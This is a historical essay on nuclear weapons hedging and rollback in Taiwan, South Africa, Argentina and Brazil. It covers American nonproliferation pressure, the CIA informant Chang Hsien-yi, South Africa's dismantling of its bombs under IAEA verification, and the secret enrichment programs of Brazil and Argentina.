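In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt research reactor, the same model as the one behind India's 1974 nuclear test. It went to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which was civilian in name but under military control. The reactor started up in April 1973. Two months earlier, the American embassy had reported that the military treated the reactor as a secret and that people were commenting on its lack of a research program.

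State Department scientists calculated in 1973 that the reactor, running constantly at full power, could make enough plutonium for one test weapon in a year. But Taiwan had no plant that could separate the plutonium in quantity. INER was building a "hot lab", a small shielded laboratory for handling radioactive fuel. Victor Cheng, a senior official of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, told the Americans that the lab would separate about 300 grams of plutonium a year, while the embassy had heard a few grams. Even at Cheng's figure, the lab would have needed about twenty years to separate enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb.

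Taiwan therefore tried to buy a larger plant, and American officials objected each time they found out. The Nixon administration vetoed a sale from the United States in 1969. In 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that a German firm, Uhde, was negotiating to supply parts for a plant. Uhde withdrew in February 1973 under pressure from the West German foreign ministry. A day after the Americans learned of this, Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, announced that his government had decided not to buy. By October Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies. An American study team went to Taipei in November, and Shen assured it that the government had "definitely dropped" the idea.

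According to Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, CIA analysts judged in November 1972 that Taiwan meant to acquire the ability to make and test a nuclear device, but was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. They doubted that its leaders would test or stockpile weapons, because that could provoke China and alienate the United States. In August 1974, American intelligence agencies concluded in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74* that Taiwan was running its program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could build a device in about five years.

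Taiwan's leaders had more reason to want that option by then. Taiwan had lost its seat at the United Nations to China in 1971, and in 1972 President Nixon promised Beijing that American forces would eventually leave the island. The number of troops fell from about 8,000 to 4,619 by 1974. The United States also removed its nuclear weapons from Taiwan that year.

### The pledge of September 1976 and what followed

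In the summer of 1976 Rudolph Rometsch, who directed safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspected the reactor and nearby buildings and became worried about secret reprocessing. American embassies were reporting that Taiwan was again trying to buy a reprocessing plant, this time from a Dutch firm. In September Ambassador Leonard Unger formally protested and demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan.

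The government answered on 12 September that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and now premier, first tried to blur the issue but then repeated the commitment to Unger in person. A few days later he and his cabinet publicly declared that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons or obtain reprocessing technology.

Within four months American officials learned that INER was still in touch with the Dutch firm. A team of American experts visited in January 1977 and told the institute's leaders how restrictive American policy had become. The embassy reported that the leaders then "sat in deep silence for several minutes". In March an official who had visited the reactor, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American that its fuel pond had an exit port outside the safeguards. Someone could have removed used fuel through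 it without the inspectors knowing, though they had not found that anyone had done so.

The new Carter administration wanted changes to the whole research program. On 26 March 1977 it instructed Unger to demand that Taiwan put all its nuclear facilities under its agreement with the United States, give up enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production, suspend the reactor and send its plutonium to the United States. Taiwan was also to avoid any work the Americans judged useful for a nuclear explosive. The following month, Chiang gave in. INER closed the hot lab, ended the Dutch deal and shut down the reactor. Only a few of its officials knew why, and the rest were told that the reactor shutdown was routine maintenance.

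The shutdown was temporary. In December 1977 the State Department set out the terms for a restart, and the reactor was running again in 1978. American officials wanted INER to convert it to low-enriched uranium fuel, which would make it less useful for a weapons program, and to give up the fuel it had already used. Both went slowly. Cable titles in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) refer to delays in moving the fuel in October 1987 and to help with the conversion that December. Ten years after the American demands, Taiwan still had the reactor and much of the plutonium it had made.

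In the summer of 1978 another American team suspected that the Chungshan Institute, the military research body behind the 1967 plan, had been secretly enriching uranium. The institute's director had not wanted the visit and did not support the government's promises. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance then wrote to Chiang, who had become president. In the State Department text of the letter, Vance warned that research on separating isotopes with lasers put American nuclear exports at risk, including equipment for power reactors that Taiwan had on order.

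Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang complained that the Americans dealt with Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he promised that his government had no intention of developing a nuclear device. At about this time, State Department briefers concluded that there was no evidence of a weapons program, though they advised watching some of INER's research closely. Not everyone in Taipei felt bound by Chiang's promise. In January 1979, just after the United States had broken relations with Taiwan to recognise Beijing, a senior official told a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer".

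### How the program turned into hedging

The fullest account of the 1980s is a 2018 book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, which their organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, summarises in *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. They found that the 1977 agreement halted work on weapon design for a time but left ambiguities that Taiwanese officials exploited. Scientists simulated nuclear explosions on computers and tested high explosives. They planned a weapon small enough for a fighter aircraft to carry inside a modified fuel tank, because the United States had prevented Taiwan from building suitable missiles. Inspectors had little chance of finding a computer program, and engineers could say they were testing explosives for ordinary weapons.

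In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the head of the armed forces, ordered INER to reach the point where it could produce weapons within three to six months. He chose that period because the military believed Taiwan could hold out for only that long against a Chinese attack. The order also required plutonium, and during the 1980s INER began building a secret, fairly large plant to separate it.

Farley (2019), in *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, draws on the book and a collection of declassified American documents. He concludes that Taiwan had no specific intention to produce a device but wanted to be able to do so within a few months, presumably too quickly for Beijing or Washington to intervene. This strategy is what Levite calls hedging.

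American pressure helped give the program this form. The 1967 plan would have provided a complete set of plants, and for the next decade Taiwan tried to buy the one it lacked. After 1977, anything large and visible risked another confrontation. The government could not finish the program but was unwilling to end it, so it turned to work that outsiders could not easily see and that shortened the time it would need to build a bomb.

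The pressure does not explain everything, because in 1972 CIA analysts were already describing a Taiwan that wanted the option of a weapon but had not decided to build one. Taiwan also had its own reasons to stop short. The island is too small for an underground test, and its leaders decided early on not to plan for one. It is hard to tell from outside how settled the policy was. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, complains that Albright and Stricker neglect many of the most important questions their subject raises, and Albright and Stricker's own summary notes that Taiwan seemed to have no firm idea of when it would use a weapon. An order to be able to build a bomb within three months would also have suited a general who wanted to build one later.

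### Chang Hsien-yi and the shutdown of 1988

Chang Hsien-yi joined the Chungshan Institute as an army captain in 1967, and the military sent him to the United States for nuclear training. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, a 2025 CNN report by Cheung, tells his story from an interview. Chang said that he and the other students knew they were there to learn how to make weapons. In 1969 or 1970, a man who claimed to work for a nuclear power company invited him to lunch. Chang refused, and learned only years later that the man was from the CIA.

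He returned to Taiwan in 1977 with a doctorate and led INER's work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. When the CIA approached him again during a 1980 trip to the United States, he agreed to talk and took a lie-detector test. He became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer he knew as "Mark" in safehouses around Taipei, where he answered questions and checked what the agency had heard from others. He also photographed documents. By the end he was INER's deputy director. Albright and Stricker found that he was not spying in the 1970s, contrary to a common assumption, so the Americans must have had at least one other source in those years.

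The CIA got Chang out of Taiwan in January 1988. American officials feared they would have to use information so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could trace it to him, according to Farley, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments. On 8 January Chang sent his wife and three children on holiday to Japan, and the next day he flew to the United States on a false passport. In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, he said he took no documents because the Americans already had the evidence and only needed somebody to confirm it.

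Chiang Ching-kuo died on 13 January, and his vice president, Lee Teng-hui, succeeded him. American officials visited INER soon afterwards and found the unfinished separation plant. The Reagan administration insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and close the research reactor for good, and that Lee renounce nuclear weapons work in writing. Lee's government agreed within about a month. The settlement also barred the military from nuclear research. Workers made the separation plant unusable by filling it with 50 truckloads of concrete, most of the island's output for a day. Taiwan shipped its heavy water to the United States that year, and the Americans removed nearly all the used fuel over the next few years. By late 1988, Farley writes, the United States no longer had significant concerns.

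Accounts differ on how close Taiwan was to a bomb. The BBC report puts it one or two years from completing one. INER had not yet separated any plutonium for a weapon, so it was well short of the readiness Hau had ordered. A Taiwanese military official later said the country had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction at about this time, but every working reactor produces one, so the claim doesn't show how close Taiwan was to a bomb.

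Estimates of how quickly Taiwan could now build nuclear weapons vary just as widely. The Taipei Times has cited experts who thought it could do so within about a year. Albright and Stricker think it would take several years, which is easier to believe because Taiwan has lost its plutonium reactor and its weapon designers have dispersed.

### Why it ended in 1988 and not in 1976

The United States had much the same leverage over Taiwan in 1976 and 1988. It sold Taiwan most of its arms and was the main supplier of fuel for its power reactors, so Taiwan risked losing both if it defied Washington. Under that threat in the 1970s, Taiwan's leaders made promises and closed some facilities, but then evaded their commitments. The threat therefore explains why they gave in whenever the Americans confronted them, but not why they did not resume the program after 1988.

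The two interventions had different results in large part because American officials took more away in 1988. In 1977 they let the reactor restart after about a year and left most of its used fuel on the island. In 1988 they closed it permanently and removed the heavy water and the fuel. A government that still has the equipment can break a promise in a week, but replacing a reactor takes years and requires a foreign seller.

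Better intelligence let them ask for this. Albright told Cheung that Taiwanese officials had good cover stories, but Chang supplied evidence they could not deny. Inspectors in the 1970s had found suspicious details, such as the exit port, that ministers could explain away or promise to correct.

Albright and Stricker report that the Reagan administration decided to act in 1987 because Chiang was dying and it feared that Hau would take power and order a bomb built. For outsiders, one weakness of hedging is that a cautious ruler can leave the means to build a weapon to a general, who might need only a few months to do it. Lee took office instead of Hau, and he probably had little wish to begin his presidency by fighting the United States over a program that had belonged to Chiang and the army.

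Democracy contributed less to the end of Taiwan's weapons program than the dates suggest. Taiwan was emerging from martial law in 1987 and 1988 but became a full democracy only in the 1990s, so no elected government chose to end the program. Burr suggests that authoritarian rule made concessions easier in the 1970s, since Chiang did not have to consider public opinion. The coming transition to democracy mattered mainly because it worried the Americans. Since then, democracy has probably helped to keep the program closed, as Weber argues, because a free press makes such work harder to hide.

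Taiwan gave up its weapons work when its formal protection was weaker than it had been in 1976 and its conflict with China was unresolved, so a stronger security guarantee cannot be the explanation. The last American troops left in 1979, the defence treaty lapsed in 1980, and in 1982 the United States told Beijing that it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Weber blames this retreat for the program's long life. Taiwan still depended on the United States for its remaining protection, and could have lost that too in a quarrel.

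According to the 1974 estimate, Taiwan could have had a device by about 1979, nine years before the shutdown. If that is right, $B$ is 1979 and $P$ is 1988, and the blocked sales of reprocessing plants mattered because they kept plutonium out of the military's hands until an informant and a new president made a lasting settlement possible. But the estimate covered only when Taiwan would be able to build a device, and there is no sign that either Chiang ever decided to build one. It is safer to conclude that the delay denied Taiwan a usable option for nine years than that it prevented a bomb.

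### The argument over Chang in Taiwan

Chang has said he acted partly because he took seriously a warning from China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that China would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. He said the Chernobyl accident of 1986 hardened his view, and that he feared ambitious politicians would use the weapons to try to retake the mainland. He also told the BBC that Chiang Kai-shek's widow and a group of generals had set up their own chain of command to speed up the work, a claim that rests on his word.

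When he published a memoir in Taiwan, the Taipei Times (2017) reported his argument that he had been loyal to Chiang Ching-kuo's policy of keeping the ability to make nuclear weapons without making them. At most, he said, he had betrayed General Hau. But the shutdown he helped bring about destroyed the ability Chiang had wanted to keep, which clearly weakens his argument.

Chang Jung-feng, who had served on Lee's national security team, replied that a colonel had no right to make such a decision and that the defection had left Taiwan without a significant deterrent. Politicians in the Democratic Progressive Party, which opposes nuclear weapons, have been almost as harsh. Lo Chih-cheng, one of its legislators, wrote a foreword to the memoir because he thought it useful to historians, but still called its subject a traitor. Alexander Huang, a professor of strategic studies, told Cheung that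 the weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing.

Chang's defenders mostly argue that the bomb would have made Taiwan less safe. Albright thinks it would have raised the risk of a Chinese attack and might have led the United States to reduce its support. He and Stricker want the government to recognise Chang as a hero. Su Tzu-yun, of a defence research institute in Taipei, points out that precision missiles can now destroy Chinese troops as they land, which is what the army once wanted small nuclear weapons for. Taiwan's warrant for Chang's arrest expired in 2000, but he has never gone back.

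## South Africa: six bombs built, then dismantled

In South Africa, delay failed to prevent the bomb. The program had produced six complete nuclear devices and part of a seventh by the time President F. W. de Klerk ended it, which makes this a case of rollback. Outsiders had much less to withhold from South Africa than from South Korea and Taiwan, which had needed foreign sellers to get plutonium, because South Africa mined its own uranium and enriched it in a plant its own engineers had designed.

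A white minority ruled South Africa under apartheid, a system of racial segregation that denied the black majority the vote. Apartheid drove away most possible allies, and no stronger state had promised to defend the country.

### An enrichment plant of its own

In the decades after the Second World War, South Africa supplied the United States and Britain with more than 40,000 tons of uranium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *South African Nuclear Program* (2018). The United States helped train South Africa's nuclear scientists and provided the SAFARI-1 research reactor and its fuel.

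The government wanted to enrich its uranium before exporting it because enriched uranium would fetch a higher price. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, writes that no other country would sell it enrichment technology, so it paid for an expensive and inefficient process of its own. Construction of a pilot plant, the Y Plant, began in 1971. The plant was fully running by March 1977 and produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. These dates come from a conference talk by Stumpf (1995), the head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, who had chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons.

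The work on explosives started with a civil purpose. In 1969 a committee of the Atomic Energy Board, the corporation's predecessor, looked into using nuclear explosions in mining, and in 1971 the mining minister permitted secret research. Prime Minister John Vorster approved developing an explosive and a test site in 1974. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) lists conflicting dates for when this became a weapons program. De Klerk and the international inspectors put it in 1974, Stumpf in 1977, and officials of the state arms company in October 1978.

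The region grew more dangerous in those years. Portugal gave up Angola and Mozambique after a coup in Lisbon in 1974. From 1975, Cuban troops with Soviet backing fought South African forces in Angola, and the Cuban force eventually reached 50,000.

### The Kalahari site and the move to Armscor

By 1977 workers had completed two test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. The scientists planned a rehearsal there in August, using a device with depleted uranium that could not produce a nuclear explosion, and a real test in 1978. On 30 July a Soviet satellite detected the site. After a second satellite passed over it, the Soviet government told the United States. The South African government abandoned the site under pressure from both countries.

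The discovery stopped a test that would have shown the world what South Africa could do, and it embarrassed the government, which blamed its scientists for poor security. It did not delay the first bomb, because the Y Plant had not yet made any highly enriched uranium and did not have enough for a device until late 1979. In November 1977 the United Nations Security Council imposed an arms embargo. In 1979 the government gave the weapons work to Armscor, the state arms company, which built a new factory called the Circle about 15 kilometres from the nuclear research centre at Pelindaba.

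In April 1978 Vorster approved a strategy for the weapons. The government would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States about them, and if no help came, it would announce them publicly or test one. According to Babbage's *White Elephants* (2004), Pik Botha, the foreign minister, later confirmed that the aim was to make Western governments intervene. The armed forces had little use for a handful of nuclear bombs in a war fought across open country, and Kelley found few signs that they had asked for the bombs.

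On 22 September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic that resembled a nuclear explosion. Stumpf denies that South Africa was responsible and points out that the country's first device received its uranium only in November. A panel appointed by President Carter thought the flash was probably not a nuclear test, but several American intelligence agencies disagreed. According to the museum's history, the flash was most likely a joint South African and Israeli test.

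### What slowed the program

The longest delays came from inside the program. In August 1979 the uranium gas in the Y Plant reacted with the hydrogen that carried it, and the plant delivered no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. The one device completed before then was meant for an underground demonstration and could not be dropped from an aircraft. Armscor finished a deliverable prototype in December 1982 but had no approved production model until August 1987.

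Accounts of those five years differ. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) attributes the gap largely to rigorous engineering work on safety and security. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who joined the agency's inspections in 1993, writes that a dummy test in about 1982 revealed a serious safety defect and that the program delivered no usable weapon until 1988. But Stumpf said that devices followed the 1982 prototype "at an orderly pace". Kelley's account is more convincing, since the IAEA's dates show nearly the same gap.

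American measures probably delayed the weapons program much less than these faults did. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for SAFARI-1, and a 1978 law barred nuclear exports to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The law also stranded uranium in the United States that South Africa's electricity utility had bought for its Koeberg power station. Stumpf does not estimate the resulting delay in years. All the uranium in the bombs came from the Y Plant, so the loss of American fuel could slow the weapons program only by forcing the plant to make reactor fuel as well. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, found that SAFARI-1 ran at about a quarter of its design power on this local fuel. By the late 1980s the country had more highly enriched uranium than its weapons needed and was diluting some of it for power stations.

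The earlier refusal to sell enrichment technology may have done more harm. A purchased plant might have given South Africa enriched uranium sooner, but the seller would probably have demanded inspections that made it hard to use the plant for weapons. By refusing, suppliers left South Africa with a slower plant that no outsider could inspect or shut down.

De Klerk took office in 1989, about two years after the first approved weapon according to the IAEA's dates, or one year after it according to Kelley's. In the notation of the two tests, $P$ came after $B + D$, so the delay was too short, though not by much. If the program had been two or three years further behind, de Klerk would have had only the demonstration device and prototypes to dismantle.

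### Isolation as a reason to build

Stumpf argues that American pressure backfired because the fuel cut-offs pushed South Africa toward the bomb and destroyed what little influence Washington had over its nuclear program. The American government had also kept the advance payment for the cancelled SAFARI-1 fuel and did not agree to return the money until 1981. Both reactors were under international safeguards, so South African officials took the cut-offs as punishment for apartheid.

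Stumpf had a motive to blame Washington for the program, because his own organisation helped to run it. Vorster approved a nuclear explosive and a test site two years before the United States cut off the fuel supply, so the cut-off can't have started the program. It may have made the government more determined to turn the explosive into a weapon, especially if that decision came in 1977, as Stumpf says.

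The claim that the United States lost influence is easier to accept. American officials had threatened to withhold a reactor loan from South Korea, and Park could keep the loan by giving way. But the United States had already carried out its threat against South Africa. Stumpf writes that the South African government also saw no point in joining the treaty while apartheid lasted, because it expected the sanctions to continue anyway.

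De Klerk made a broader version of this argument in his memoirs, which Babbage quotes. He wrote that South Africa would never have undertaken the program if not for its growing isolation and its sense of confrontation with the rest of the world. Isolation seems to have strengthened the motive for the bomb under Vorster and his successor, P. W. Botha, who expected the isolation to last. De Klerk wanted to end that isolation, so it became a reason for him to give up the bomb.

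### The decision and the dismantling

In September 1985, before de Klerk took office, Botha set the program's first limits by capping the arsenal at seven devices and stopping work on plutonium weapons. Stumpf sees this in retrospect as possibly the first sign of a reversal. But Botha also allowed research on a more advanced design to continue, and Armscor built a new laboratory for it. In 1988, engineers inspected one of the Kalahari shafts in case the government wanted a test.

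De Klerk became president in September 1989 and within two weeks appointed a committee of experts to examine the weapons policy. Stumpf recalled that the president told its first meeting the weapons would be a liability, and that the only debate was how to get rid of them. The committee recommended dismantling in November, and de Klerk agreed. The Y Plant closed on 1 February 1990. The next day de Klerk announced that he would lift the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main black opposition movement, and release its leader, Nelson Mandela. On 26 February he gave the written order to dismantle the weapons, whose existence was still secret.

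South Africa began dismantling the first weapon in July 1990. The planners had considered removing half of every device first, which would have disarmed the country faster. De Klerk chose to take apart one complete device at a time, so South Africa kept a shrinking deterrent until the last one was dismantled. Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor appointed by de Klerk as independent auditor, thought the slower method would also help the staff get used to the decision to disarm.

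South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. The last weapons uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September, and the safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. The treaty did not require members to report past programs, and de Klerk did not reveal South Africa's until his speech to parliament on 24 March 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, he said he wanted to end worldwide suspicion and open the way to trade in civil nuclear technology.

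### Three explanations

De Klerk's own account starts with the end of the threat. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed on the withdrawal of Cuban troops and on independence for Namibia, which South Africa had ruled since the First World War. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and Soviet power in Africa was fading. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) adds that he had never really accepted the case for the weapons and found the idea of using them on neighbouring countries appalling. This calls for some caution, because Babbage lists him, as minister for minerals and energy, on a committee under Botha that had recommended building six more devices.

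The end of the war explains why the weapons seemed unnecessary, but not why de Klerk destroyed all of them so quickly. Babbage cites the political scientist Peter Liberman, who objected that a small remaining arsenal would not have endangered South Africa and that dismantling it saved little money. Officials put the annual cost at about 70 million rand, including the Y Plant. The war also seems to have had little influence on the program's pace. Botha capped the arsenal in 1985, when the fighting was going badly, and stayed in office for months after the 1988 agreement without ordering the weapons destroyed.

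The evidence that de Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation is more direct. According to his foundation, Pik Botha advised him soon after de Klerk's inauguration to release Mandela, dismantle the weapons and join the treaty. Barletta and Ellington report that de Klerk told his advisers in September 1989 that both apartheid and the nuclear program had to end. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined the treaty. Babbage objects that ending apartheid would have been enough to win acceptance abroad, and that South Africa could have joined later. She is probably right about general sanctions, but the 1978 law tied nuclear trade to the treaty, so domestic reform alone would not have restored that trade.

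Babbage prefers a third explanation, that de Klerk wanted to keep the weapons from a government led by the ANC. She draws on Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who found that new democracies sign binding human rights agreements partly to restrict what later governments can do. De Klerk expected to hand over power, so a treaty that limited his successors would do little to restrict his own government. Babbage points out that he acted almost as soon as he was elected and later assured the public that the country could never build a bomb again. The ANC had received support from Libya and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and foreign news reports suggested that it might sell nuclear material or technology to Cuba and the PLO.

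De Klerk denied this motive in 1993. According to South African History Online, most participants also denied it, some American and British officials took it seriously, and the surviving records do not settle the question. The denials are weak evidence, since few politicians negotiating with Mandela would have admitted to such a fear. But Babbage's evidence is circumstantial, and a president in a hurry to end sanctions would have moved just as fast. The ANC had shown no wish for nuclear weapons. De Klerk's government also left hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the country, which is odd if its main worry was who would govern next. Babbage could answer that the treaty put the uranium under inspection.

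Babbage cites other scholars who claim that from the late 1980s the United States pressed Pretoria to disarm because Washington expected the ANC to take power. This claim depends heavily on one South African academic, Renfrew Christie.

The three motives are compatible. De Klerk's wish to end South Africa's international isolation best explains the decision, and the end of the war made it easy to carry out. Fear of the ANC may have added urgency, though nobody has shown that he would have kept the bombs without it. All three motives depended on a president who had decided to negotiate an end to white rule, so political change at home mattered in South Africa, as it did in Argentina and Brazil.

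### Verification after the records had gone

South Africa had not told the inspectors who arrived in November 1991 about its weapons. They came to check whether the country had declared all its nuclear material, so they had to reconstruct what the Y Plant had produced since the 1970s. The uranium-235 that entered the plant in natural uranium had to equal the total in its enriched products, depleted waste and losses. A shortfall could have meant that somebody was hiding enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

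The plant's waste was hard to account for because staff had never measured it accurately, since it was worth so little. More than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium held far more uranium-235 than the enriched product did. In September 1992 the inspectors reported apparent discrepancies. They went through thousands of operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, allowing for shutdowns and chemical losses. A year later the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa's declaration matched the plant's capacity. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the 1993 disclosure had helped by letting inspectors count the uranium that had passed through the weapons.

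After the disclosure, the inspectors also had to confirm that the weapons were gone. South African History Online estimates that the government had destroyed 12,000 documents. But Armscor still had records of the uranium it had removed from each weapon, and the inspectors matched them to the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts. Armscor had also kept construction logbooks, which the inspectors compared with the identification numbers on leftover parts. They found no records of how the demonstration device had been taken apart, or of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments.

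South African officials filled many of the gaps by letting the inspectors visit any site they asked for and interview the staff. But the officials ruled out questions about delivery systems and foreign suppliers, so the inspectors could not test de Klerk's claim that no other country had helped. According to the museum's history, South Africa had traded uranium to Israel for tritium, a gas used in advanced weapons, and had used Israeli missile technology. In July 1993, Armscor filled the Kalahari shafts with concrete while inspectors watched.

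Destroying some of the records would have made sense no matter who governed next. The inspectors recommended destroying the remaining design drawings, which could have helped anyone build a bomb. Policy papers could not have helped with that, yet officials destroyed the last of them on the day of de Klerk's speech. As a result, the reasons for giving up the weapons are still disputed, although the number of weapons is well established.

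The IAEA then lost most of its own working files on the 1993 visits. Kelley writes that staff found some in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed these the following year. Inspectors had returned to the main sites in 2004 and found no sign of nuclear weapons work. In 2010 the agency formally concluded that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use.

### What became of the uranium

South Africa dismantled its bombs but kept the uranium. Albright estimates that the Y Plant made about 990 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about 385 of which went into the seven weapon cores. Workers melted down the cores and stored the metal under safeguards. From 1994 the SAFARI-1 reactor used some of the country's most highly enriched uranium as fuel, and technicians irradiated less enriched material in the reactor to make medical isotopes. South Africa became one of the world's leading suppliers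 of these isotopes.

The reactor switched to low-enriched fuel in 2009, which removed one of the main civil reasons for keeping the stock. Albright estimated that 700 to 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained at the end of 2014. Much of it was in used fuel or waste from isotope production, but 220 to 250 kilograms was unused and enriched to 80 or 90 percent, enough for about four weapons like the old ones. A new program would still have to rebuild the factories and find skilled people while under inspection, but it would already have the fissile material, which had taken South Africa most of the 1970s to obtain. The United States wanted South Africa to send it most of the stock. An American official had expected 770 used fuel elements to arrive in 2012 and 2013, but by late 2014 South Africa had not shipped them.

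## Argentina and Brazil: rivals that opened their programs to each other

Argentina and Brazil never built a nuclear weapon, and scholars disagree about whether either country tried to. Some count both among the states with early-stage weapons programs. Historians working in newly opened archives find that neither came close to a full weapons program. The disagreement matters here because delay can prevent a bomb only if a country wants to build one.

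Generals ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985 and Argentina from 1976 to 1983. Both governments rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair and began enriching uranium in secret. They also claimed a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions" for work such as digging canals. This makes their intentions hard to judge, because the same device can serve as a bomb. The two countries conceded this in a 1991 treaty, which stated that "no technical distinction can be made" between peaceful and military explosives.

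### The evidence for and against a weapons program

Most of the evidence for a weapons program comes from Brazil, and *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) collects much of it. President Ernesto Geisel, who governed from 1974 to 1979, told his National Security Council that Brazil did not intend to build nuclear weapons but should leave the option open. In November 1984 the council's secretary, General Venturini, signed a secret paper on the "parallel program", a group of military projects outside international inspection. The paper, which the president formally approved, listed the production of what it called peaceful nuclear explosives among the program's aims. In 1995 Venturini told the newspaper Folha de São Paulo that Brazil could have used them to dig a channel.

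The army's part of the parallel program is the hardest to explain as civil research. The army planned a graphite reactor fueled by natural uranium, which made no economic sense as a source of power but could produce plutonium. France had made the plutonium for its first bomb in a similar way.

On 8 August 1986 Folha reported that the air force had drilled shafts for nuclear tests at Serra do Cachimbo, a remote base in the Amazon. Brazilian officials told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste, and the government denied until 1990 that it had a test site. Brazil had no fissile material to test at the time, but the shafts could still have been early preparation for a test, since South Africa had also finished its Kalahari shafts before it had enough uranium for a device.

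The argument that the parallel program was not a weapons program rests on documents and interviews that became available much later. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, concludes that the program aimed at low-level enrichment and that any talk of highly enriched uranium referred to a distant and indefinite future. Each of the three armed services had its own laboratories because they were competing for money, not because of a grand plan. Some officers wanted a weapon one day, but they never gained much political support. The navy, which won the contest for funds, argued against weapons because it wanted reactors for submarines.

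Spektor writes in Americas Quarterly (2015) that foreign intelligence services overestimated both countries' nuclear programs. In a September 1982 estimate, American intelligence analysts warned that an Argentine nuclear device could push Brazil to seek a weapon as quickly as possible. But Brazil's own agents in Buenos Aires reported that year that Argentina was the Third World's strongest candidate to join the nuclear powers, though it was not building a bomb.

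The evidence that Argentina sought nuclear weapons is weaker than the evidence that Brazil did. Researchers have found no sign that anyone with power in Argentina considered a weapons program. The country's secret enrichment plant looked suspicious, particularly because its power reactors ran on natural uranium, which is not enriched. Argentina was also working on reprocessing, and many foreigners took the secrecy itself as proof of a weapons program.

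Goldemberg and colleagues go further, writing that two decades of access to confidential papers have produced no evidence that either country had a program to build weapons. They are not neutral witnesses, since Goldemberg served in the Brazilian government that shut down the military projects and both of his co-authors worked for the inspection agency the two countries later set up. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with a 1984 document they describe, in which a president approved making nuclear explosives. Spektor is more careful and warns that documents on the parallel program are scarce.

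Argentina is best described as having acquired nuclear latency for prestige and industrial reasons. Brazil was hedging. For some years, building a nuclear explosive was one of its government's official aims, though its laboratories were far from able to make one.

### Export restrictions and the turn to home-built plants

Brazil had first planned to import its nuclear industry. In the late 1960s it bought a power reactor from the American company Westinghouse, which made Brazil dependent on enriched uranium from the United States. After India's nuclear test in 1974, American promises to supply the fuel became unreliable. In 1975 Geisel's government signed an agreement with West Germany for eight large reactors by 1990, at a cost of about $10 billion, along with plants for enrichment and reprocessing. The United States vetoed the transfer of centrifuges, so the Germans instead offered an untested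 enrichment process called the jet nozzle.

In 1977, according to Spektor, President Carter persuaded the West German government to withhold the enrichment and reprocessing technology. Goldemberg and colleagues think the deal also had serious weaknesses. The Brazilian government had presented it as an answer to the oil crisis, but most of the country's electricity came from dams, so reactors would have saved little oil. By 2022 Brazil had finished only one of the eight reactors.

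American pressure helped to slow Brazil's nuclear industry, but it also pushed Brazil towards enriching uranium without inspections. The German agreement had unusually strict safeguards, which covered equipment and information as well as nuclear material. The army, navy and air force began their own projects in 1979 without any safeguards, so the refusal to sell had the same drawback as in South Africa. One argument for Carter's policy is that an inspected plant can train engineers who later build a secret copy, as American analysts had feared in South Korea.

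In Argentina, the restrictions and the secret plant are more directly connected. In March 1978 Carter signed the export law that also affected South Africa. It required buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities. Three months later, officials at Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission proposed a secret enrichment laboratory. Roberto Ornstein, who ran the commission's international affairs, later said the decision was a consequence of Carter's policy.

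The commission built the plant at Pilcaniyeu, a hamlet in northern Patagonia. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through a long series of porous membranes. The lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly more easily, so each stage enriches the gas a little. The engineers had to develop membranes that could survive the corrosive gas. They enriched their first gram in February 1981, and the junta announced their success in November 1983.

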